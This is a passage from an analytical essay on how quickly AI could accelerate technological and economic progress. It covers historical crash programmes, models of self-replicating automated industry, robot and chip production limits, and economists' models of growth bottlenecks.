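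### What money and urgency can compress

The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, is the usual example of how quickly a government can develop a technology when it wants to. German chemists discovered nuclear fission in December 1938. The US Army took charge of the work in the summer of 1942, and scientists tested the first bomb about three years later, in July 1945. The project cost around $23 billion in 2018 dollars, according to Grace, and employed more than 100,000 people at its peak.

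Much of the money went toward saving time. The project's leaders didn't know which method of producing bomb material would work, so they built plants for several at once. They started building one enormous uranium plant before anyone had found a suitable material for its filters. Like the developers of the COVID-19 vaccines, they overlapped stages and accepted that some of the spending might be wasted.

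Nobody knows how long an ordinary peacetime programme would have taken. If it would have taken 20 years, the project was about seven times as fast. To be 100 times as fast, it would have had to finish the same work in 73 days (own calculations), and the plants alone took much longer than that to build.

The Soviet bomb gives a better idea of how long a technology takes to build when much of the research has already been done. By 1945 Soviet spies had obtained a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb, and Soviet scientists largely copied it. They tested theirs in August 1949, four years after Stalin ordered a crash programme. The stolen design probably saved them a good deal of time, but they checked much of the information for themselves, and they still had to find uranium, build reactors and extract plutonium in a country devastated by war.

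### Kurzweil's 20,000 years

In 2001 the inventor Ray Kurzweil forecast that the twenty-first century would bring about 20,000 years of progress at the rate of the time, because the rate was doubling every decade. If the first decade runs at twice the starting pace, the second at four times and so on, the century adds up to

10 × (2 + 4 + 8 + … + 1,024) = 20,460 years

On this schedule, the world should have made about 100 years of progress by the end of 2025, and the pace should now be 8. If the pace doubles smoothly instead of in steps, the figures are 67 years and nearly 6 (own calculations). Neither has happened. Since 2001, US income per person has grown more slowly than its long-run rate of 2% a year, and total factor productivity (TFP) shows no acceleration of that size. The recent pace in mathematics is higher than Kurzweil's schedule requires, but that speed-up began only in 2026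 and is limited to one field.

Kurzweil also expected that by about 2023, $1,000 would buy computing power equal to that of the human brain, which he put at 2 × 10^16 calculations per second. A leading graphics card then cost about $1,600 and performed roughly 10^14 calculations per second at standard precision, or about 10^15 at the low precision that AI uses. His forecast that AI would reach human level by 2029 looks much more plausible today than it did in 2001.

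The predicted total of 20,000 years of progress is harder to judge, because half of it is due in the last decade of the century and less than 1% was due by now. If technology has advanced at its ordinary pace since 2001, it would have to average about 270 years of progress per calendar year from now on to reach that total by 2100 (own calculation).

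## How quickly could factories, robots and supply chains grow?

Factories make the equipment that laboratories use and the parts that go into prototypes. As manufacturers produce more, they also gain experience that lowers their costs, a pattern known as Wright's law. If machines could build more machines without human workers, production might grow far faster than it ever has. Researchers call this an industrial explosion.

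In the most detailed calculation of how fast an automated economy could grow, output doubles about every year, assuming no new inventions. Such growth would speed up technological progress only by giving researchers and inventors more resources.

### Three stages

Davidson and Hadshar (2025), in *The Industrial Explosion*, expect production to speed up in three stages. In the first, AI does the thinking while people still do the physical work. They think this could raise physical output about tenfold within a few years. Part of the gain would come from office workers moving into physical jobs after AI replaces them, and part from AI directing each worker so that ordinary workplaces run as well as the best.

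A tenfold rise in output is ambitious. According to the third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026), a series of articles by the physicist Damon Binder, a US factory near the top of its industry makes about 50% more from the same inputs than an average one. If every factory reached that level and twice as many people did physical work, output would at most triple (own calculation). Even tripling output would require more equipment for the extra workers, and the rest of the tenfold rise would have to come from better technology and still more equipment.

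In the second stage, robots replace the human workers, and automated factories build more robots and factories. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that with today's physical technology, this system could copy itself about once a year. They expect the doubling time to shorten as the factories gain experience. In the third stage, very small machines assemble products from molecules and copy themselves within days or weeks. Davidson and Hadshar base this estimate on how costs have fallen with experience and on how fast small organisms reproduce.

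Production data can test the first doubling time, about a year. The final one depends on machines that nobody has built.

### How an economy could copy itself

*AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) tests the one-year figure with input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from every other. The economist Wassily Leontief developed the method in the 1930s, and the mathematician John von Neumann worked out how to find the fastest rate at which an economy described this way can grow.

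Suppose an economy has only two industries, steel mills and machine shops. Each machine in a mill makes two tonnes of steel a year. Each machine in a shop makes two new machines a year, using a tonne of steel for each. If 100 machines are split evenly, the mills make 100 tonnes of steel and the shops turn it into 100 new machines. If these start work the following year, the economy will have doubled. No other split does better. For example, with 60 machines in the shops, the 40 in the mills would make only enough steel for 80 new ones.

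In a larger economy, each good must satisfy

output = amount used up in production + replacement of worn-out equipment + g × equipment in use

where g is the growth rate and "equipment in use" means only equipment made from that good. The calculation finds the mix of industries that allows the largest g. In the example, the shops' output of 100 machines equals g × 100, so g is 100% a year.

Binder applies this method to 2017 data for 402 US industries and finds that a fully automated economy could double its output about once a year. Today's economy grows much more slowly, mainly because extra factories would have no one to staff them. People therefore consume about four-fifths of what they produce, and most of the rest replaces worn-out equipment. If factories could also make robots to staff them, reinvesting far more would be profitable.

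Robots would be cheap compared with the workers they replace. A $30,000 robot that works around the clock and replaces labour costing $30 an hour pays for itself in six weeks. Binder writes in his essay that even if robots and chips cost ten times as much, growth would not change much. The first part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, which models 398 industries, shows a larger effect. If robot bodies cost ten times as much and replacing a worker takes ten times as much computing, the doubling time at today's operating hours rises from 1.2 to 2.1 years.

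The same article adds several other costs and delays for factories that run day and night. Each row in this table includes the costs and delays from the rows above it.

| Assumption added | Doubling time |
|---|---|
| Labour is free | 10 months |
| Robots and computing cost money | 11 months |
| Mining and energy need more equipment | 12 months |
| New equipment and buildings take time to install | 14 months |
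| People consume part of the output | 26 months |

The share of output that is consumed rather than reinvested has the largest effect on the growth rate, and people can choose that share. Binder's essay gives a doubling time of 20 months if the economy reinvests half its output. He expects competition between companies and countries to push reinvestment higher.

Delays lengthen the doubling time because equipment produces nothing until it is running. In the two-industry example, an extra year of installation would cut growth from 100% to 62% a year, so doubling would take 17 months (own calculation). Binder finds that the US economy would double in well under two years even with construction delays.

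Energy would limit growth more than metals would. Building enough equipment for an economy four times as large would use up most of the world's oil reserves. Switching entirely to solar power and batteries, at the prices expected for 2030, would lengthen the doubling time from 11 months to about 18, not counting construction delays.

### Getting there from today's economy

Today's economy makes too few machines to start growing at that rate. Suppose only 10 of the 100 machines in the example begin in the shops, while the rest make steel for consumer goods and cannot switch. The economy gains 20 machines in the first year and, if all 20 go to the shops, 60 in the second.

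The second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* models this transition for 71 groups of US industries, while keeping consumption at or above today's level. In the model, machinery and metal production double within months because the economy makes so little of either today. Electricity production takes about four years to double, because power stations need a lot of equipment and the industry is already large, and then about two more years to double again. For example, if half of output is reinvested and construction delays last half a year, the first doubling takes 4.3 years and the second takes 2.3.

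In the model, a single planner directs investment towards growth from the first day. Real investors might take years to agree on where to invest, and governments could refuse permission to build. On the other hand, companies might have built many robots and power stations before AI could do every job. Binder thinks regulation would slow growth but not prevent it, because a country that allowed robots would soon be much richer than its neighbours.

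A commenter on a Forethought podcast argues that Binder's analysis shows an industrial explosion is possible but does very little to show how likely it is. That seems right, because Binder's result depends on AI controlling robots well enough to replace people in every kind of physical production. He points out that people have used remote-controlled arms to handle radioactive material since the late 1940s, so machines can do skilled work when something intelligent controls them. But nobody has run a whole supply chain that way.

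Growth could continue for a while even if a few tasks still required people. If people had to do one task in 20, workers freed from the other 19 could move to it, and production could grow 20-fold, or just over four doublings, before labour ran short. After that, growth would depend on automating the remaining tasks.

### Robot production now

Denain and Rivière (2026) begin their study for Epoch AI, *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, by estimating how many robots the world made in 2025 and how quickly yearly production has been doubling.

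| Type | Made in 2025 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoid robots | 16,000 | 6 months |
| Four-legged robots | 81,000 | 10 months |
| Robotic arms | 570,000 | about 8 years |
| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | 33 million | 3.5 years |
| Drones | 16 million | 2.7 years |

The growth figure for humanoid robots is the least reliable guide to the future, because production is growing from almost nothing and most buyers want the robots for research or publicity, since they cannot yet do much useful work. Robotic arms do useful work in large numbers, but their production is growing slowly.

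If robots suddenly became able to do most manual work, manufacturers would have strong reasons to expand. Denain and Rivière looked at earlier surges in demand, such as those for fighter planes and tanks in the Second World War and for drones in Ukraine. In the most comparable cases, the yearly growth multiple became 1.4 to 2.2 times as large. A similar surge would cut the doubling time to 5–8 months for four-legged robots, and to 10–16 months for robot arms, wheeled robots and drones. But governments created the wartime surges partly by taking over car factories, and demand for a robot that could replace most workers might be much larger.

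The first step would be to build new factories. In China, building one and starting production can take as little as 6 to 9 months, though 10 to 12 is more usual. In most Western countries it takes two years or more, though a company could convert an existing car plant in 6 to 10 months. Making 10 million humanoid robots a year would require about 20 factories the size of Tesla's in Texas, with 40,000 to 120,000 people to run them.

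Parts are a tighter limit, especially precision reducers. A reducer is a set of gears that slows an electric motor's fast spin and increases its turning force, so that a small motor can lift a heavy limb. The humanoid in Denain and Rivière's calculation needs six planetary reducers, for joints such as the thighs, and four cycloidal ones, for joints such as the elbows. The world makes about 3 million planetary and 2 million cycloidal reducers a year. Even if all of them went into humanoids, there would be enough of each type for only about 500,000 robots a year.

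That is roughly 30 times the number made in 2025, so if humanoid production doubled every six months, it would reach the limit in two and a half years (own calculation). Suppliers can raise the limit, since making reducers does not require the ultra-clean rooms that chipmaking does. Denain and Rivière think reducer production could grow 10- to 30-fold by 2030 if demand surged. If the surge came at the end of 2027, they consider 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year clearly achievable by the end of 2030, and 5 to 10 million plausible.

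A year's production of ten million robots would do the work of only about 1% of the world's workers, even if each robot worked around the clock and replaced four people (own calculation). Denain and Rivière mostly leave out robots that help build other robots, which would speed up production once enough of them were working. They also assume that ordinary human managers run the expansion.

A participant in Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* expects slower growth, with 10 to 20 years between the first fully capable prototype and 100 million to a billion affordable robots. He compares it to driverless taxis, which work but still need years to replace ordinary ones. By contrast, if the world made 10 million humanoids in 2030 and production then doubled every year, the total would pass 100 million in 2033 (own calculation). The longer estimate includes time for regulatory approval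 and for making the robots cheap and easy to repair, which an estimate of factory capacity can miss.

### Doubling the supply of chips

Advanced chips may be harder to supply than reducers. A commenter on the first part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* suggests that doubling leading-edge chip production every year could be the hardest part of doubling physical production, but expects that this would still allow fairly fast growth.

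Only the Dutch company ASML makes the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines that these chips require. Inside each machine, a laser hits tens of thousands of droplets of molten tin every second, turning them into a hot gas that gives off ultraviolet light. Mirrors then direct the light, because glass lenses would absorb it. The German companies Zeiss and Trumpf make the mirrors and the laser, respectively. Both companies rely on their own specialised suppliers and measuring equipment.

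ASML has sold only a few hundred of these machines and sells several dozen a year. To double the number in use within a year, it would have to make about as many in that year as it has made so far, or very roughly six times its present output (own calculation). Zeiss would first need more equipment to polish and measure mirrors. Chip makers would need new factories, which commonly take two to four years to build and bring into full production, and many other machines to deposit, etch and inspect the layers of each chip. Once a factory is running, each wafer still spends months in it.

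AI could shorten many of these steps, but getting six times as many mirrors would still require building a new workshop first. After a chip factory is built, engineers must also adjust it until most of its chips work, so Binder includes a separate delay for this.

Chips might hold back the rest of the economy less than this suggests. Binder estimates that an eight-chip server, which costs $425,000 including its share of the data centre, could replace more than 100 workers. Data centres make up only about 0.5% of output in the fastest-growing economy he models. Forethought estimates that AI software currently doubles in efficiency every six months. If that continued, the same chips could control twice as many robots every six months.

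The estimate of 100 workers is very uncertain. It assumes that replacing a person takes about as much computation as a human brain performs, and plausible estimates of the brain's computation span a factor of 10,000. At the top of that range, each server would replace only about one worker (own calculation), and chips would become a serious limit.

### What faster production would do for research

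If scarce equipment and materials limit research, they take the place of research effort in the earlier formula for the long-run pace, which becomes

long-run pace = ln(2) ÷ (doubling time in years × ln(1.04))

The table applies this formula to several doubling times (own calculations).

| Doubling time of research inputs | Long-run pace |
|---|---|
| 26 months | 8 |
| 1 year | 18 |
| 8 months | 27 |
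| 4 months | 53 |
| 9 weeks | 100 |
| 32 days | 200 |

An industrial explosion at Binder's rate would therefore support more than a century of progress per decade, but not a century per year. The pace could be higher if equipment only partly limits research. In the formula that MacAskill and Moorhouse use, if thinking grows 5-fold a year, doubling equipment every year raises the long-run pace from 29 to 34 (own calculation).

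The slow start also limits progress in the first decade. If research inputs doubled every year from the beginning, that decade would bring about 80 years of progress. If they instead followed Binder's schedule for electricity, doubling first in four years, then in two, then every year, it would bring about 30, though the pace would reach 9 years of progress per year by the end (own calculations, with λ at 0.75).

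Laboratories could get much more equipment before the whole economy grows, however, because research is only about 3% of the economy and equipment is a small part of research. Governments and companies could divert machines from other uses, and machinery is one of the industries that could double within months. Diverting machines would make the speed-up start sooner, but could not sustain it alone.

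The energy available on Earth also limits how far growth can go. Humanity uses about 18 terawatts, and the fourth part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* estimates that solar panels covering all land would supply about 6,000. That is 330 times as much, or just over eight doublings. At any speed, each doubling of the limiting input eventually supports about 18 years of ordinary progress, so this increase would support about 150 years (own calculation). Research limited by physical inputs could therefore sustain a pace of 100 years of progress per year for about a year and a half, unless it took a larger share of the energy, used it more efficiently or moved into space.

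### Could production double every nine weeks?

Existing methods come closer to nine weeks than the one-year figure suggests. Binder's first calculation assumes that robots work in factories designed for people, but the third part of his series leaves out offices, driver's cabs and other things that only human workers need. It also assumes companies can build cheaper machines that wear out sooner, since a machine that lasts 30 years is wasteful if the economy will be thousands of times as large after ten.

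Some older production methods would also become attractive again if robot labour were cheap. A steel mill from 1947, for example, used more workers but less equipment for each tonne of steel. Binder estimates that such changes would allow a doubling time of four to eight months without new technology. He doubts that existing or past methods could do much better.

At higher speeds, delays become much more damaging. If each unit of equipment can make κ units a year, and new equipment takes time to enter service, the growth rate g satisfies

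g = κ × e^(−g × delay)

The following table gives the κ needed for two doubling times, ignoring wear (own calculations).

| Delay before equipment works | Copies per year to double yearly | Copies per year to double every 9 weeks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.7 | 4 |
| 3 months | 0.8 | 10 |
| 6 months | 1 | 28 |
| 1 year | 1.4 | 198 |

A factory system that takes a year to build would have to make nearly 200 copies of itself a year to reach a pace of 100. More productive machines alone are therefore a poor way to get there. Companies would also have to cut the time between making a part and using it to a few months or less.

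The fourth part of the series examines whether better technology could make energy production grow this fast. Binder designs a solar panel made of thin plastic film that robots unroll on the ground and pin down with steel staples. It weighs about 100 grams per square metre and needs to last only a year. Copper cables carry the current to a converter that raises the voltage, and aluminium lines carry the power 1,000 kilometres to users. Batteries made from iron ore store some of the power for the night.

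If making materials takes as much energy as it does today, this system would need about ten days to produce as much energy as went into it. Smelting aluminium accounts for about three of those days. The smelters and factories also take energy to build. A smelting cell must run for 16 days before the energy in the aluminium it has made equals the energy used to build the cell. Once the factories, processing times and construction delays are included, the system could double in 16 days. Binder's designs all have doubling times between ten days and a month, even with 12 days of transport at every link in the supply chain.

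These figures describe how fast the economy could grow if energy were the only limit, but other industries could expand more slowly. In Binder's model of current technology, even free energy would shorten the economy's doubling time only from about seven months to five and a half, because machine tools and steel would then limit growth. He says complex products such as robots and chips might limit it more. The design also relies on solar materials that companies do not yet make at scale, and on a battery catalyst that has worked for hundreds of hours but would need to last a year. Known reserves of iodine and caesium would run out after fewer than three doublings of world energy use, though engineers could probably find substitutes or other sources.

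### Machines that grow like living things

Living things copy themselves much faster than factories do. Some algae double every few hours in good conditions. Their cells contain ribosomes, molecular machines that follow genetic instructions to assemble proteins. *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, from the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that ribosomes prove that powerful molecular machines are possible. Ribosomes can also make hard materials indirectly, because the proteins they build help the body form bone. A sufficiently intelligent designer might use ribosomes in new ways or replace them with something better.

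Engineered organisms might be easier to develop than fully artificial machines. A commenter on Davidson and Hadshar's essay notes that fruit flies can double their total mass every one to three days, and suggests growing many small creatures and then merging them into larger biological robots. These robots could build factories without depending on a worldwide supply chain.

Fruit flies multiply this fast only while someone supplies the food, and algae stop when they run short of light or nutrients. Binder notes that algae do not generate electricity, hold a large structure in shape or carry energy over long distances. An economy of biological robots would have to do all of these things or build other machines that could. Epoch AI says the growth of fruit flies proves that physical things can double quickly, but is weak evidence about what AI could build.

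Artificial molecular machines would face some of the same physical limits as Binder's solar grid. If they stored energy overnight and sent it across a country, they would need batteries and power lines, and their doubling time would probably still be weeks. If they did everything locally, Binder cannot rule out a doubling time of several days for energy production. Either doubling time could be short enough for a pace of 100.

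Once a self-copying machine existed, multiplying it would take little time. One gram of machines that doubled every two days could become a billion tonnes in 100 days, if energy and materials kept up (own calculation). But engineers would first have to develop such a machine through slow rounds of experiments with ordinary laboratory tools. Epoch AI wants studies of how hard a future technology would be for AI to develop, but it knows of only one public example, Binder's work on energy.

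Laine (2025) imagines a gradual path in the fictional scenario *A History of the Future, 2025-2040*. Factories multiply their robot capacity about fourfold a year in the early 2030s. Nanotechnology arrives by the mid-2030s as better medicines, batteries and materials, rather than as a single machine that can make everything. Robots gain fingertips that can weld and deposit materials very precisely, but they still build things in factories.

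Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of the *AI 2027* scenario, objected in the comments that progress seemed to slow mysteriously around 2030. Laine replied that AI kept improving but still needed expensive experiments, and that by then almost nothing was held back by a lack of intelligence. Kokotajlo agrees there would be bottlenecks but expects them to matter less. He thinks superintelligent AI would take a year or two to build a robot economy that grows as fast as grass, though he says he isn't confident.

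They agree more about ordinary factories. Kokotajlo considers a doubling time of about a year reasonable for technology slightly better than today's, since Tesla has built factories in about a year that then produced roughly their own weight in goods each year. He compares technology near the physical limits to grass or algae, which he says double in a week or less. He describes Laine as expecting doubling times of around a year for decades, but the scenario's robot workforce doubles about every five months, growing from the equivalent of 1 billion people in 2035 to 4.5 trillion in 2040. If research equipment grew at the same rate, it would support a long-run pace of about 43 (own calculations).

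A doubling time of nine weeks would be enough for a pace of 100, so the economy would not have to grow as fast as grass. Kokotajlo's schedule depends more on how long it takes to develop the first fast-copying machines. Nobody knows how many rounds of experiments that would take. If it took 20 rounds of a month each, engineers would need 20 months, which fits his estimate of a year or two. With three-month rounds, they would need five years.

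## Would faster research speed up the whole economy?

Research could advance quickly in a few fields without doing much for the economy as a whole. MacAskill and Moorhouse treat overall progress as an average, so very fast progress in mathematics and software can make up for slow progress in medicine. Benjamin Jones thinks slow fields matter more than this, because slow tasks hold back research within a field and slow industries hold back the rest of the economy. Industries need each other's products, so a hospital with perfect software, for example, would still be limited by its supply of nurses, beds and electricity.

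The elasticity of substitution determines how much slow industries limit overall growth. Suppose two industries each account for half of all spending, and workers can move freely between them. Productivity grows at 100 times the ordinary pace in one and at the ordinary pace in the other. On the first day, overall productivity grows at 50.5 times the ordinary pace, whatever the elasticity. The table shows how this changes over time if the ordinary pace is 1.25% a year (own calculations).

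| Elasticity | Pace after 1 year | After 3 years | After 5 years | Years of progress in first decade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 30 | 8 | 2 | 89 |
| 0.5 | 36 | 14 | 5 | 121 |
| 1 | 50.5 | 50.5 | 50.5 | 505 |
| 2 | 78 | 98 | 100 | 945 |

At an elasticity of 0.5, people buy more of the fast industry's products as they get cheaper, but spend less on them overall. The industry's share of spending falls from a half to 4% in five years, after which its progress adds little to economic growth. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease, after William Baumol, who observed that a string quartet still needs as many musicians as it used to. At an elasticity of 1, spending shares stay the same, and a simple average of the industries' growth rates correctly gives the growth of the whole economy.

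Even at 0.5, the first decade brings more than a century of progress, but nearly half of that comes from workers moving into the slow industry. If workers couldn't change industries, the decade would bring about 65 years of progress (own calculation).

In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, Aghion, Jones and Jones applied this reasoning to AI and found that bottlenecks could limit growth no matter how fast other tasks improved. They also found that growth could explode if AI automated every task in both production and research.

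Computers are a good test of whether real industries behave like the upper rows of the table. Their share of US business income fell from about 4.3% in the late 1990s to 3.0%, even though computing power grew enormously. That points to an elasticity below 1, at least for computing, so Benjamin Jones has the better argument about output and incomes. But a simple average can still be reasonable for tracking which technologies exist, since a working fusion reactor is an advance even if electricity is a small part of spending.

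### How automation has produced growth

*Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) measures how much weak links have mattered in the US economy. Charles Jones also introduced the growth equation. In their model, production requires a fixed set of tasks, with an elasticity of 0.3 between them. Either people or machines can do each task, and companies choose whichever is cheaper.

A company switches to a machine when its cost falls to that of a worker, so it saves nothing on the day it switches. The gain comes later, because machines keep improving faster than people do. If a task costs $100 either way today, and machines improve at it 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people, the machine will do it for about half the human cost in 20 years (own calculation). Adding up such gains across the economy gives

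TFP growth = baseline + capital's share of income × (improvement of machines − improvement of people)

The baseline covers people getting better at their tasks and all other sources of productivity growth, such as better products. For US private business from 1950 to 2023, Jones and Tonetti put the baseline at −0.1% a year at most and the machines' advantage at 3.6 percentage points at least. Capital received 35% of income on average, so the machines' advantage accounts for essentially all of the 1.2% yearly growth in total factor productivity.

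Better machines could not have sustained economic growth without also taking over more tasks. As machines improve at a task, it becomes cheaper and takes a smaller share of spending, as computing has. This lowers capital's share of income, while automating new tasks raises it. The two effects have roughly balanced for decades.

Jones and Tonetti estimate what would have happened if companies had stopped automating new tasks in 1950 but machines had kept improving at the tasks they already did. Those tasks would have become so cheap that capital's share of income would have fallen almost to zero, instead of rising to 42%. At least 87% of the growth in total factor productivity between 1950 and 2023 would not have happened.

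That figure falls to 57% at an elasticity of 0.1 and would be about 70% at 0.2 (own estimate). It depends even more on how quickly companies automated tasks, which nobody has recorded. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT to list essential tasks in each industry and judge how far companies had automated each one in different years. By this measure, machines did about a third of tasks in private business in 1950 and 81% in 2023. In recent decades they took over roughly 1.7% of the remaining human tasks each year.

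If the true rate was half as high, the advantage of machines would shrink from 3.6 percentage points to 0.1, and most of the effect of freezing automation would disappear. The 87% is therefore much less certain than it looks, although few people would doubt that automation contributed a great deal to growth.

### Why infinite software would add only 2%

Software accounts for about 2% of US GDP. Suppose AI made everything that software now does infinitely productive. In Jones and Tonetti's model, if nothing else changed,

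output after ÷ output before = (1 ÷ (1 − share of GDP))^(σ ÷ (1 − σ))

where σ (sigma) is the elasticity. At 0.5 the exponent is 1, so output rises by about 2%. At their preferred value of 0.3 it rises by only 0.9% (own calculation). People would have unlimited software but no more houses, food or nursing care than before.

The same formula gives surprisingly small gains for much broader automation. Tasks that earn half of all labour income make up about a third of GDP, and making them infinitely productive would raise output by 19% at an elasticity of 0.3. That equals about nine years of ordinary growth in income per person (own calculation).

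But the formula leaves the displaced workers idle. If they could all do the remaining human tasks as well as the people already doing them, output would rise by about 48%, even without more machines (own calculation). Companies would then have reason to build more machines for the larger workforce, which would raise output further.

The 2% also leaves out inventions. It measures what people would gain from more of the software they use today, and excludes any new battery or robot that AI researchers might design with that software. We can infer very little from it about what would happen if AI did most research.

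### Two simulations of the future

To study the effect on the whole economy, Jones and Tonetti build a second model in which a fixed share of output pays for research. They describe a flywheel in which research improves machines, the machines take over more tasks and raise output, and the higher output provides more money for research.

The model's forecast depends on which past trend continues. In the first scenario, automation continues as it has in US business since 1950. Growth in the March 2026 version of the model rises from 2% a year to only 2.5% by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13% higher than if growth had stayed constant. In the second, machines throughout the economy improve as quickly as they have in the computer industry. Growth approaches 10% a year by 2040, and income becomes infinite shortly before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. Infinite income is impossible,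 so the equations must stop applying before then.

Growth stays low for so long because the last human tasks constrain everything else. At 1.7% a year, the share of tasks that people do would take about 170 years to fall from 19% to 1%. At 4%, roughly the rate in the computer industry, it would take about 74 years (own calculations, assuming constant rates, although the rate rises in the model).

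Whether growth eventually explodes depends on how strongly the flywheel feeds itself:

feedback = (yearly improvement of people + automation rate ÷ (1 − σ)) ÷ output growth

Growth explodes if feedback is above 1 and levels off if it is below 1. With people improving 0.5% a year, output growing 3% a year and companies automating 1.7% of human tasks a year, feedback in the model is 0.95. This implies that growth would eventually reach 19% a year, after a very long transition. For the computer industry, feedback is about 2.

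An automation rate of 1.75% would bring this formula to 1 (own calculation). The measurements are far too imprecise to distinguish that from 1.7%, so we cannot determine from the historical data whether growth would explode in the distant future. The next few decades are more predictable within the model. In the first simulation, the results do not visibly differ for 75 years between a case where machines can eventually do every task and one where people must always do 3% of them.

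The projections have changed repeatedly. Projected incomes after 40 years were 19% above trend in Jones's February slides, 13% in the March paper and 15% in his May slides. In the fast simulation, projected growth in 2040 rose from 9.6% in the March version to 13% in the May version.

The newest version, Jones and Tonetti's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), appeared on November 23 as a US National Bureau of Economic Research working paper. It probably uses an elasticity of 0.2. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) gave that value in July, and the value also fits a figure in Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), where replacing half of all inputs raises GDP by 19% (own calculation). At 0.2, infinite software would add about 0.5% to output instead of 2%.

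Even with these revisions, the fast simulation's main limitation is that it starts in 2020 with growth already above 4%. The real economy grew more slowly than that, so the simulation shows roughly how long an acceleration would take once every industry automated as quickly as the computer industry has, but its dates are not forecasts.

### When fields of research speed each other up

In Jones and Tonetti's model, research and production use the same mix of tasks, so AI cannot automate research before it automates production work such as nursing. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models several fields of research separately. Industries still depend on one another in this model, but an advance in one field can speed up progress in the others.

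Two kinds of feedback drive growth in their model. In the technological feedback, better AI software can help design chips, and better chips run more AI researchers, who can work on software, chips or anything else. In the economic feedback, new technology raises output, and a richer economy can spend more on research. Once AI does the research, that money can buy more chips to run the AI.

Both kinds of feedback have to overcome fishing out, the rising difficulty of new advances. As an invented example, suppose each doubling of software quality leads to another 0.6 of a doubling in software and 0.3 in chips, while each doubling of chip quality leads to another 0.6 in chips and 0.3 in software. Doubling both then leads to a further 0.9 of a doubling in each, followed by 0.81, 0.73 and so on, and progress fades after about ten doublings in all. Now suppose the extra output also pays for enough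 research to add 0.2 of a doubling in each field every time both double. The total rises from 0.9 to 1.1, so growth explodes, with the next rounds bringing 1.1, 1.21 and 1.33 doublings.

Neither field could sustain this alone, since 0.6 is well below 1. With many fields of different strengths, the test is whether the largest eigenvalue of the table of links is above 1, because a single sum no longer works. This eigenvalue measures how much the whole network multiplies its own growth in each round.

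Davidson and colleagues then run a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress. In the simulation, AI takes over all software research but only 5% of research tasks in other fields. It still reaches a singularity, the point at which growth becomes infinite, within six years.

Just 5% could matter so much because existing estimates of the returns to AI software research lie close to the dividing line, so a little help from other fields could be enough to cross it. This also makes the result fragile, because slightly lower returns in software would require much more automation elsewhere. The limits of software and the time it takes to make chips would also keep growth below the simulated path.

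### What separates the two papers

The models differ most in how quickly AI takes over tasks. Jones and Tonetti's slower simulation starts from an automation rate of 1.7% a year and their faster one from about 4%. Davidson and colleagues assume that AI has already automated all software research and find that bottlenecks do not prevent explosive growth if AI automates the remaining tasks fast enough. If the share of tasks that only people can do halved every year, it would fall from 19% to 1% in just over four years, compared with 170 years at Jones and Tonetti's slower starting rate and 74 at their faster one (own calculation).

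Other assumptions push in the same direction:

- Jones and Tonetti apply the strong fishing out that Bloom and colleagues measured in the whole economy. Estimates for AI software are several times more favourable.
- They keep investment at 20% of output, whereas Binder expects an automated economy to reinvest far more.
- They keep the list of tasks fixed. A tractor counts as a better way to till the soil, but no invention can make a task unnecessary. A cheap vaccine does exactly that when it removes the need to treat a disease.

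Jones and Tonetti report that allowing for new goods leads to many of the same predictions, though it would make their model considerably more complicated.

Davidson and colleagues' account of the order of automation is closer to what is happening. OpenAI's agents already complete a large share of research tasks in a field where almost everything runs on computers, while robots still do very little nursing. Jones and Tonetti have the stronger argument about what happens to incomes if that gap persists. Their examples of tasks that could need people for decades include rewiring a renovated building and looking after a confused patient with dementia at night.

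Bayesian Investor, a blogger who heard Jones speak, thinks general-purpose robots will speed up the whole economy. He expects them to match a typical human worker by about 2030, and growth to reach at least 30% a year by 2040. After that, he argues, the elasticity between human and machine tasks would stop mattering, because the remaining weak links would be inputs such as energy. Most of Jones and Tonetti's industry data end in 2017, so they could hardly reflect the recent change in AI. But Bayesian Investor supports his date for the robots mainly by extrapolating from AI's progress on cognitive tasks to physical ones.

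Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, expect AI's abilities to keep growing explosively but consider economic growth above 10% extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years. They think 4–5% is more reasonable. They list much higher forecasts from people in the industry, including 10–15% from Amodei and an economy that doubles every year in the 2030s from Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic. If incomes ordinarily grow 2% a year, these forecasts convert to the following paces (own calculations).

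| Forecast | Yearly growth | Pace |
|---|---|---|
| Jones and Tonetti, past patterns continue, 2075 | 2.5% | 1.2 |
| Moll and Imas, next 10–15 years | 4–5% | 2–2.5 |
| Amodei | 10–15% | 5–7 |
| Jones, all machines improve like computers, 2040 | 13% | 6 |
| Bayesian Investor, by 2040 | at least 30% | at least 13 |
| Douglas, 2030s | 100% | 35 |

A century of ordinary growth raises incomes more than sevenfold, so even doubling them every year would fall far short of a century's growth in one year. People who expect technology to move at a pace of 100 must therefore either expect much faster growth than anyone in the table does or think that most of the new technology will not raise incomes at first.

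Economists and AI optimists already know the main arguments. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes their disagreement largely to the weight economists give to weak links. Asterisk's *Why can’t technologists and economists agree on AI?* (2026) suggests that the two groups start from different beliefs about how the world changes, which would explain why they haven't found common ground even when paid to.

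In a journal article that 虎嗅网 published in Chinese, Charles Jones writes that economic growth could exceed 5% a year if AI eventually automates nearly all weak links. He finished the article before he took a paid job at Anthropic in June.

### Regulation

Government rules, as well as technical limits, can create weak links, for example by restricting where people may build or who may treat patients. Suppose rules stopped all productivity growth in industries that account for a quarter of spending, while everything else became infinitely productive. At an elasticity of 0.5, output could still rise 16-fold if displaced workers could move into the regulated industries, equal to about 220 years of ordinary TFP growth. If the rules also kept new workers out, for instance through a fixed number of licences, output could rise only fourfold, equal to about 110 years of growth (own calculations).

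Regulation on this scale would therefore allow a century of progress, but progress would become very slow once the other industries had made their gains. Stricter rules, or rules in more industries, would allow less progress before this slowdown.

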